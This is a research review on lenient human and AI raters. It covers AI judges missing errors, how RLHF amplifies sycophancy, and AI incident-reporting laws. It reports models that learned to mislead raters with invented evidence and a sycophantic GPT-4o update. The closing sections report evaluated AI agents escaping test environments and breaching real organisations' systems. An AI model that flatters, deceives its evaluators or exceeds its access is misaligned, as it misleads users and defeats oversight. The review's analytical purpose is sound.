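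*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. In this experiment, two older open models reviewed 165 conference submissions. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clear acceptances 6.8. The models, reading only the text, gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. Their scores were at least 3.6 points too high for the clear rejections but at most 0.4 points too high for the clear acceptances, so comparing scores would not cancel out the leniency.

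Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers, such as an abstract with a larger speed-up than the results section. The models caught 12.1% of the errors in their reviews, or 22.2% when instructed to cross-check claims. Some of the misses therefore came from not checking, but the models still missed 78% of the errors when asked to check. The high scores may be partly due to leniency, but models that overlook so many contradictions probably also overlook other reasons to mark a paper down.

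Other AI judges are harsher than people. Sunkavalli had 12 models score 977 practice essays for a Brazilian exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, one model scored 30 points above the human raters, and the other eleven scored below them, by up to 189 points. Every model scored the same essays, so these gaps reflect real differences in severity. Yet the models' correlations with the human scores were nearly the same (0.47 to 0.56), so a developer who chose a judge by correlation would miss the 219-point gap between the most generous model and the harshest. Similarly, in *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how models handle human rights, three of the four AI judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the opposite.

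AI judges can also be lenient about particular things. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine language models ranked social media comments by hatefulness much as people did (a correlation of 0.92), but they were less likely than people to agree that a comment was dehumanizing or called for violence or genocide. Adjusting each model's scores by a single number for its overall severity would not remove this difference. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked at what remains after such an adjustment. Small open models gave unusually erratic scores for whether a summary matched its source, while people were more erratic about whether it read coherently.

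An AI judge can notice a failure that never gets recorded. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined 220 test conversations with an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. An AI judge reviewing them wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Most of the notes concerned the shopping cart or the step where the customer confirms the order, but the scoring form had categories only for intent, personalization and brand voice. The judge filed nearly all of these notes under brand voice. None became a recorded failure because the final pass or fail check did not use the judge's scores, so a stricter or more observant judge would not have changed the result.

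### Blind spots that judge and model share

The September 2026 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues shows how an AI judge can go wrong even in a direct comparison. The researchers took good answers to 500 difficult questions and had a model plant an error in each, in four different ways: swapping cause and effect, replacing a name or number, reversing a condition, or removing something essential. In one example, the model removed the words that limited a database deletion command to inactive accounts, so the command would have deleted every account.

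Two models then revised the 2,000 damaged answers, with and without simulated user feedback on how to fix the error. They did the same for 1,000 answers that real users had complained about, after the researchers filtered out complaints that reflected only personal taste.

| Problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | Under half | About 80% |
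| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Even feedback that only marked the answer as wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys, raised the correction rate for planted errors by 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen.

A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged the revisions against each other without seeing the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked only at cases where the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not. For real complaints, the judge chose the fixed revision in 34% of cases when Gemini 3 Flash had written the answers and 54% when Qwen had. For planted errors, the figures were 55% and 81%.

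The judge could also declare a tie, so 34% is not necessarily worse than guessing. More seriously, an AI also decided whether each revision had fixed the user's complaint, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a person's (a kappa of 0.24). The results for planted errors are better evidence because the kappa was 0.81, and there the judge still failed to choose the repaired answer in almost half of Gemini's cases.

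Constant leniency can't explain this, because it would have cancelled out. The judge could also usually recognize the planted errors. When it compared an original answer with a damaged copy that was almost identical except for the error, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. It seems to have missed the error once the answers also differed in tone and layout. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that it favoured stylistic changes over changes to the content.

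They also found signs that a model is worse at judging errors that it struggles to fix. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's answers, it was right 88% of the time on errors it could fix alone and 72% on errors it could fix only with feedback. This is consistent with a shared blind spot, though some errors may just be hard for any model.

Such blind spots arise because a judge relies on its own knowledge to grade answers. If the judge and the model it grades both learned the same false fact, the wrong answer will look correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models. When the researchers used one model's answers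 to grade others, this judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were incorrect. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT-based judge may give high marks to clinical text containing errors that GPT models systematically miss.

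Adding more judges helps less than one would expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The usual formula for correlated measurements shows how many independent judges they are worth:

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

A panel of copies of one model is even less useful. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated a correlation of at least 0.94 within panels of Qwen3 judges.

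A user may have information that both the model and the AI judge lack, such as what an airline's staff said about a refund. A developer therefore can't assume that an AI judge will catch the failures that forgiving users don't report.

### How to check the raters

The best first step is for the team to mix responses with known errors, and some with no errors, into the ordinary work and record how often each rater catches each kind of error. If a rater catches 45 of 50 blunt errors but only 15 of 50 flattering ones, the overall rate of 60% would hide the rater's weakness on flattering errors. Even with 50 flattering errors, the rater's true catch rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 43%, so a handful of test items per rater is not enough. The team can also use these rates later to help correct a count of failures.

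Known-error items fail if the answer key is wrong. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in creative writing, they found in a manual check that 41% of the altered answers were still valid. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, and raters may learn to recognize them. The team should include real failures that experts have confirmed, and replace the items regularly.

If a second reader reviews the first reader's work, the team can also plant false error marks. Riley and colleagues marked random words as major errors, and their translators left 13% of these marks unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other. One translator left 79% unchanged. A few of the random words may really have been errors, but a rater who accepts nearly four in five marks is probably trusting them without checking.

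To find out why a rater passed a known error, the team should ask about errors separately from quality or preference. The rater first scores the response, then says what is wrong with it. Finally, the team shows the rater the error and asks whether it should change the score.

| Score | Did the rater name the error? | After seeing the error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | Yes | Keeps the score | Leniency, or disagreement with the standard |
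| Too high | No | Lowers the score | Failure to notice |
| Too high | No | Keeps the score | Failure to notice, and probably leniency as well |

Asking the same rater all three questions can go wrong because the questions affect each other. Raters who know that a question about errors is coming will read more suspiciously, and their scores will no longer resemble those from ordinary work. Using different people for each question, as Hosking and colleagues did, avoids this but can't show whether the person who gave a high score had noticed the error. A team could use separate groups for most of the work and put all three questions to a small random sample. In Sunkavalli's test of AI judges, asking about each quality in a separate request roughly halved the halo effect. The form also needs a category for every kind of failure that matters, or the judge may record a lost order as a problem with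 brand voice.

Raters must also score some of the same responses, because otherwise the Rasch model can't separate rater harshness from response quality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per response, with enough overlap to connect all the raters. But overlap only shows how raters differ from each other. If they all miss the same flattering errors, they will agree, and only the known errors will show that they are too lenient. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* likewise warns that agreement statistics can't establish the amount or type of inaccuracy.

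The team can use shared items and trusted scores to adjust for severity. In Sunkavalli's test, correcting each AI judge's average against 100 human-scored essays reduced the typical error from 191 to 160 points out of 1,000. The gain was modest because the correction removes a judge's constant severity but not its mistakes about particular essays. Averaging repeated scores from the same judge doesn't remove those mistakes either. The correction also stops being valid when the model behind the judge changes. One update lowered scores by 133 points, which would have looked like a sharp decline in the students' writing. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions was usually enough to detect four of the five changes Sunkavalli studied, while the smallest took about 100 essays.

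Retraining makes sense for raters who are unusually lenient or severe. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging those in the top and bottom 2.5% on each measure, but this rule would flag almost nobody in a small team, and it can't detect when the whole team is lenient. Retraining should match the cause. A lenient rater needs examples of what the standard requires, while a rater who misses errors may need more time, better sources or knowledge of the subject. The closest equivalent for an AI judge is changing its instructions, but in Alharbi's experiment most errors still went undetected after this change. After any retraining, the team should test again with new items, including responses without errors, because a rater criticized for leniency may start marking correct responses as wrong.

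## Seeing how lenient feedback changes a trained model

Developers use people's judgements to train models as well as to measure them, so an error that raters let pass can become more common. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines the usual method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, and the developer uses their choices to train a preference model, which predicts which response people would choose. The chatbot then writes new responses, the preference model gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Nobody has to read the new responses, so any leniency in the original choices affects far more text than the raters saw.

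### A forgiven error, step by step

Many preference models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into the chance that people prefer one response to the other:

chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, each response wins half the time. Training the preference model means finding scores that match the choices people made.

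Suppose a user asks a chatbot to check a business plan. Response A points out that the plan underestimates costs. Response B calls the plan excellent and repeats the wrong cost figure. The error lowers B's score by 1.0, but the praise raises it by 0.6, so B ends up 0.4 below A. Under the formula, A wins about 60% of comparisons, so training favours A.

If the raters notice the error but forgive half of it, it lowers B's score by only 0.5. B is then 0.1 ahead, so A wins only about 47.5% of the comparisons and training favours B. Leniency would cancel out if it raised both scores equally, but only B has an error to forgive. At 40% forgiveness, the remaining penalty of 0.6 exactly offsets the praise and training favours neither response. Above 40%, it favours B.

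A developer who sees A win 47.5% of the time can't conclude that raters forgave anything, because other causes give nearly the same result:

| What the raters do | A wins |
|---|---|
| Count the whole error | 59.9% |
| Notice the error and forgive half of it | 47.5% |
| Half miss the error, and the rest count all of it | 47.7% |
| Count the whole error, but value the praise at 1.1 instead of 0.6 | 47.5% |

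Retraining might make raters less forgiving or help them catch more errors. Enjoying praise isn't a mistake, since people may reasonably prefer a friendly answer, but a single choice between answers A and B doesn't separate friendliness from accuracy.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can bias all the raters in the same way. Adding raters and checking whether they agree won't remove that bias.

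### How training enlarges a small preference

A 52.5% majority for B sounds harmless, but training can turn it into a habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of the process, in which the chatbot seeks high scores but pays a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour:

new chance of a response = old chance × e^(β × score) ÷ a constant that makes the chances add up to 1

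Here β is the strength of the training. Suppose that before training the chatbot gives an answer like A 80% of the time and one like B 20% of the time. The formula then gives these shares for B:

| Strength of training (β) | B, if raters counted the whole error | B, if raters forgave half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 3% | 29% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 40% |
| 20 | Under 0.1% | 65% |

At a strength of 10, forgiveness doubles the share of flattering answers, while the same training without forgiveness could almost eliminate them. Real training only approximates this formula, so the table shows the direction and possible size of the effect but is not a forecast.

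Shapira and colleagues show that the effect also depends on how often the chatbot gave the bad answer before training. If B made up 1% of answers instead of 20%, training at a strength of 10 would raise it only to about 2.7%. A chatbot that rarely gives the bad answer before training is therefore less likely to learn to agree with a mistaken user.

The average score can also mislead, because when training optimises strongly for the score, a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can make flattery more common even if most flattering answers score badly. In the researchers' computational experiments, preference models often scored agreement above correction, and this changed the trained model's behaviour in every set-up tested.

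### Pleasant answers and high ratings

People rate agreeable answers highly, even when the agreement is bad for them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either sided with them or disapproved of what they had done. The people it sided with became about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

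Across the three experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses 9% to 15% higher in quality. They were also more inclined to return to the sycophantic chatbot, by 13% in the live chats, and frequently described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This is evidence that participants enjoyed the responses and didn't notice the sycophancy, rather than that they forgave it, because people can only forgive a fault they have noticed.

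The experiments had no neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. So the gap may come as much from people disliking criticism as from their liking praise. Either way, a preference model would learn to score the supportive answer higher.

Lenient feedback matters for predicting where training will stop. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot, GPT-5.4-mini, with versions instructed to put accuracy first, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic. In the study, 200 people each discussed policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four chatbots.

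| Version | Correct after pressure to accept a wrong answer | Average satisfaction, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 3.76 |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 4.41 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | Not significantly different from ordinary |

The accuracy figures come from a separate benchmark, so participants never saw those errors and could not have chosen to overlook them. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder, and the study can't separate the effect of its tone from the effect of its tendency to disagree. But a developer who trained a model only on user satisfaction would still have some reason to move away from the most accurate version.

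The developer would have no such reason to add flattery to the ordinary version. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that people rated a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points) and less enjoyable (by 0.03 points) than the baseline. They suggest that companies may already have adjusted their models to the level of sycophancy users like.

One result seems to contradict this. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one to continue with. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. The results are consistent if people like some validation but get little from more of it. User ratings might then keep a chatbot's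 flattery at its present level rather than increase it, which would still be a problem for a developer trying to reduce it.

### Half a million rated conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for the same pattern in ratings from ordinary use. This is a different Sharma from the one who led the interviews about feedback. They sampled more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled each conversation for the risk that it would distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some risky conversations, Claude had answered "CONFIRMED" to users who believed that relatives or intelligence services were stalking them. In others, users had asked it to decide whether their partner was abusive, or to write every message they sent to someone they were dating.

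Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Among conversations where the text suggested that harm had already happened, the share was still above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when they seemed to regret a judgement or action. Some of the users with regrets had sent a message Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

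The users with false beliefs probably never noticed a failure, so their thumbs-up was sincere. The users with regrets had noticed, and as a group they did not overlook it. This doesn't show that people stop forgiving an AI once they see the harm, because the researchers identified these cases partly from expressions of regret. They would probably have missed a user who regretted a message but said nothing about it.

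The ratings are also limited because each one covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Few users leave ratings, and Anthropic cautions that those who do may over-represent both very good and very bad experiences. The AI labels were approximate too. More than 95% came within one level of a human's label, but the scale had only four levels, so a conversation labelled "moderate" might have seemed "mild" to a person.

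Risky conversations also made up a growing share of the rated sample over the year. This may be because better models make fewer basic mistakes, so users have fewer of them to complain about. If so, as models improve at code and facts, a growing share of the feedback developers receive would come from personal advice, where users' approval is a poor guide to quality.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues then tested whether a preference model had the same bias as users' thumbs ratings. They created 3,600 conversations in which a user might make a request such as asking the AI to confirm a doubtful belief, and kept the 360 most likely to produce a harmful answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, chose the best from larger and larger sets of these, to approximate the effect of stronger training.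 If it favoured answers that took over the user's judgement, such answers should have become more common among its choices as the sets grew.

Their frequency did not change much. So this preference model did not reward such answers as strongly as the raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it would do little to correct a chatbot that already gave them. The prompts were artificial, and the AI that graded the answers sometimes treated two of them differently for no apparent reason. Such random errors can hide a weak preference, so the test can't rule one out.

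### Errors that become harder to see

Training a model can make people more likely to miss its mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then paid people to judge whether the output was correct, giving them three minutes for each question or ten for each program. People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output after the models were trained, but its correctness barely improved.

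People also became worse at spotting errors. They accepted 41% of the wrong answers about the passages before one version of the training and 65% after it. On the programming task, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. The question-answering model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read.

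Forgiveness can't easily explain this. The judges earned more for correct verdicts, so they had a reason to reject every error they saw. In the worked example, the share of raters who missed B's error stayed fixed at half. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that this share can rise during training, because answers earn more reward when raters miss their errors. A developer who collected new ratings of the trained model's answers might see approval rise and conclude that the training had worked.

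These models had about 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than current ones, and the judges had little time. We can therefore infer little about today's chatbots from the percentages, but ordinary users are often short of time too.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, mentioned earlier, shows the problem in a commercial product. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

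An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone choosing to reward flattery. Suppose the main reward puts a flattering answer 0.5 below an honest one, while the thumbs data put it 1.5 above. If the thumbs get 20% of the weight, the flattering answer is still behind:

0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 1.5 = −0.1

If their weight rises to 30%, it moves ahead by 0.1. Even if each reward looks sensible when tested separately, a small change in the balance between them would reverse what the model learns.

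The results of OpenAI's standard tests and small user trial looked good before release. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The updated model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

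OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and let some users try updates early and comment directly. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as hallucination or personality even when user tests looked good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published a few days earlier, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

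This is good evidence that user approval can mislead a company about a release. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs reward caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a test that removed only that reward. It also provides little evidence about forgiveness, because users in the trial may have enjoyed the flattery or not recognised it, and a thumbs-up doesn't show which.

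### How much training still depends on users

Nobody outside the companies can say what share of the human feedback used in training comes from users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that human feedback "continues to play a central role" in training after the first, text-prediction stage. They also noted that developers now often train on artificial examples written to follow a set of principles. Human feedback includes the choices of paid raters, so its central role doesn't mean that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users are central.

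According to OpenAI's 2025 account, its rewards depend on whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published principles, and whether users like them. The account doesn't give the weight of each factor. The company also considers users' opinions outside training, when it decides what to release. A company could remove user ratings from the reward and still select for flattery by releasing whichever version users liked best.

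Some evidence suggests that companies are limiting sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann found that leading models were not becoming more sycophantic, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across its model generations. But the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini in Naveed and Fain's study still agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on tests where a neutral model would score about 50%.

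### Which remedies address which cause

The most natural remedy for errors that users miss at first is to ask for ratings after the consequences are known. The Claude data give this some support, since approval was low where users had come to regret what they did. But users who had adopted false beliefs stayed satisfied, so waiting is not enough unless someone shows them what was wrong. Relying on long-term satisfaction has the same weakness.

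Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered a trial that could separate some of the causes of lenient feedback. The plan was for 800 Americans to answer multiple-choice questions and rate an AI's answers. Half would learn the correct answer before rating, and half afterwards. If people favour wrong answers that agree with them only when they don't know the truth, the main problem is that they don't notice the errors. If they still favour those answers once they know, they must be enjoying the agreement or forgiving the error. The registration contains no results.

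A developer can also simulate the consequences of lenient feedback. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to advise shoppers on products such as televisions. A larger model played the shopper, bought something and rated the advice. When it rated the advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell, until the shopper would have been better off buying nothing. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did.

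In the other version, the shopper learned whether the purchase met its needs before rating the advice. Satisfaction and real value then rose together, and the chatbot told the shopper that no television on offer had 8K. The method works because the simulated outcome depends on the product's features, which the chatbot can't change by describing them attractively. People in a follow-up study also made better purchases with the chatbot trained this way and were more satisfied with it.

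Shopping suits this method because someone can check whether a television has 8K. It would be much harder to simulate whether a person should have left their partner, and the chatbot could learn the simulator's wrong assumptions. Hindsight also doesn't prevent forgiveness. A real customer might learn that the television lacks 8K, decide it doesn't matter much, and still give five stars, so asking whether the product had the feature is safer than asking whether the customer is happy.

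Checkable rewards don't depend on opinion. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and praise doesn't affect a proof checker's result. Shapira and colleagues note that if such a reward favours bad answers, the developer has specified it wrongly, which can easily happen. Wen and colleagues' programming reward used only the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate the checks that people usually made, and the model learned to write wrong programs that passed people's tests. More thorough tests would help with code, but most personal advice can't be tested in an equivalent way.

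Written principles can cover advice, because a developer can state that accuracy matters more than agreement. In Naveed and Fain's study, an instruction like this raised accuracy under pressure from 59.6% to 81.9% and left general knowledge about the same. But someone still has to judge whether an answer follows the principle. OpenAI's principles already discouraged sycophancy when it released the April update. An AI judge can apply principles to far more answers than people can, but it may miss the same errors as the chatbot. And if the developer chooses between versions by user satisfaction, it may still reject the version that puts accuracy first.

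The most direct remedy is to give user ratings less weight or to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the worked example, this penalty would be 0.1, just enough to cancel B's lead, and flattering answers would stay at 20% however strongly the model was optimized. The penalty prevents the damage but doesn't produce the improvement that stricter raters would have. It also requires the developer to know when the user is wrong, because a penalty on all agreement would discourage the chatbot from confirming true statements.

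Developers would lose useful information if they ignored users completely. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that users' complaints helped models fix errors that an AI judge often failed to credit, and users sometimes know facts that no judge has. A thumbs-down is probably more useful for finding conversations to review than as a training reward. A careful reader can tell a real error from an accurate answer that the user disliked, and the developer can train on the reader's verdict. Personal advice that gets a thumbs-up should be reviewed the same way, because users gave above-average approval to some of the conversations most likely to mislead them.

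## Judging how complete incident reports are

Regulators, researchers and the public can't read users' conversations with a developer's AI, so they learn about AI failures mainly from incident reports. Reporting an incident takes much more effort than clicking thumbs-down, because a person has to connect the harm to the AI, find out where to report it, and convince a company, an official or an editor that it matters. A user who has forgiven the failure has little reason to make that effort.

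### Five routes to a record

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer to take too much of a cold medicine. The customer is dizzy for a day and then recovers. The failure could reach a record in five ways:

| Route | What the customer must do | What others must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Through the pharmacy | Complain to the staff | Recognise the chatbot's part and tell the developer |
| Through a doctor | Mention the chatbot | Report the advice as well as the dizziness |
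| Through the press | Contact a journalist or post about it | Publish a story, which a database then picks up |
| Directly to a regulator or database | Find the form and fill it in | Read the report and accept it |
| Through the developer's logs | Nothing | Read the conversation and spot the wrong dose |

A customer who forgives the chatbot, or who blames the cold for the dizziness, will probably not take any of the first four routes. The second route can also produce the wrong record, because a doctor may report a drug reaction without learning that a chatbot suggested the dose. The last route doesn't depend on the customer, but the log contains the bad advice and not the dizziness.

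Jake Moffatt's complaint reached Air Canada by the first route and the public databases by the third.

### What the press passes on

People submit reports of possible incidents to the AI Incident Database, usually as links to news stories. Editors then decide whether each report describes a new incident or one already listed. The OECD's monitor uses software to search news articles for AI-related harm and group articles about the same event. The OECD acknowledges that the results are probably only a subset of all incidents.

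Both therefore depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. Journalists need stories that readers will find new or alarming, preferably with a named victim, a famous company or a court ruling. A death might make headlines in several countries, but a day of dizziness would rarely be covered.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the press covers one in 10 striking failures, such as a death after a chatbot's medical advice, and one in 100,000 dull ones, such as a misstated refund rule. If 100 striking failures and a million dull ones happen in a year, each kind adds 10 entries to the databases. The two kinds look equally common there, although the dull kind happened 10,000 times as often.

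Trends in the number of entries are also hard to interpret. Reporters may stop covering a type of failure, such as chatbots inventing refund rules, once it is no longer new, so entries for it could fall while it becomes more common. Total entries could rise because AI does more harm, because more reporters cover AI, or because the software gets better at finding articles.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate in 2025 or 2026 of the share of AI incidents that these databases miss. Making one would require an independent list of incidents to compare them with. The two databases are poor checks on each other because both rely on the press and so are likely to miss the same events. For now, an entry is good evidence that a kind of harm can happen, but readers can infer almost nothing about how rare a harm is from a lack of entries.

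### What three laws require

A legal duty to report could fill some of these gaps, because it doesn't depend on a journalist's interest. The three best-known duties differ in whom they cover and when they start.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers, defined much as in California |
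| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", most of which require death, injury or catastrophic damage | The same four kinds |
| Deadline | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened; 24 hours for the same imminent risks |
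| Status in December 2026 | Little practical effect until December 2027 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Covers small harms that users forgave? | Only some breaches of rights | No | No |

Under the Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), three kinds of incident count only if someone is hurt or a catastrophic risk comes true. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It also has to come from a short list of causes, such as help with building a weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A wrong refund rule isn't on the list, and it would take more than 1.2 million awards like Moffatt's to reach the financial threshold, even if Canadian dollars were worth as much as American ones. The fourth kind requires no injury, but it covers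 only models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

When the law was new, critics told CalMatters (2025) that its definition of catastrophic risk left out disinformation and discrimination. Users might also not notice these harms, or might notice them and let them pass.

New York's version sets a tighter deadline of 72 hours. According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance guidance, that period begins when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state announced an enforcement team on 17 November. The tighter deadline and bigger fines won't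 lead to reports of smaller harms, though, because the definition of an incident is the same. Arnold and Llerena, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), note that Illinois uses it too.

The EU's duty is broader. As adopted in 2024, Article 73 covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. A business that uses such a system must also tell the provider about any serious incident it identifies. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 73 has little to apply to until then. Most ordinary customer service chatbots would fall outside it even after that, because they are not high-risk. A separate duty in Article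 55 already applies to the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, but it too covers only serious incidents.

The part of Article 73 about fundamental rights comes closest to catching many small harms. In its summary of the European Commission's draft guidance, the certification company AI CERTs gives the example of credit scoring that systematically excludes certain groups. Each rejected applicant loses one loan and may never learn why. The experiments on hiring suggest that those who do find out may be less outraged than if a bank manager had rejected them for the same reason. Few would complain, and no single complaint could prove the pattern, so the provider would have to find it by comparing results across thousands of applicants.

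California and New York also let members of the public report incidents, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential online portal. The portal is unlikely to help with failures that users have forgiven. Its form must include a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which is hard to answer without legal training. Officials must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. California's yearly summaries, which begin in 2027, cover only incidents that officials have reviewed, so a report from the public could be left out of the published figures.

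A more basic weakness of all three duties is that the deadline begins when the company discovers the incident or has good reason to suspect it. If users forgive a failure and the company doesn't look for it, the deadline never begins.

### A breach below the threshold

An incident in the summer of 2026 tested California's law. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. According to KQED, Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

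Arnold and Llerena argued that same month that the law might not require a report. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the category about deception could apply. Whether it did depends on whether the models deceived OpenAI, whether the test was designed to bring out deception, and whether the event showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A state official said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" (Mission Local, 2026). The legislator who chaired the hearing said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

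That remark points to a problem with any record that contains few or no reports. The regulator can't tell whether there were no serious incidents or whether companies missed them, decided they didn't qualify, or broke the law by not reporting them. The Hugging Face breach at least shows that the reporting threshold matters. If such a public event was too small to report, the many failures that individual users forgive would be too small as well.

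Later that month OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law, also concluded that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

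Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that under the law, companies must reach a conclusion about an incident before they report it. A company often can't tell whether a model was being deceptive until someone has investigated, and the report is meant to start that investigation. They would instead require a report when an event is unexpected, shows advanced ability in a dangerous field, or reveals a failure of safety or security. To keep this from flooding a small office with reports, they say the reports can be short and the less urgent ones can be submitted periodically.

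### Incidents that came to light without a complaint

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began searching on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The models were doing security exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had neither noticed the activity nor contacted the company.

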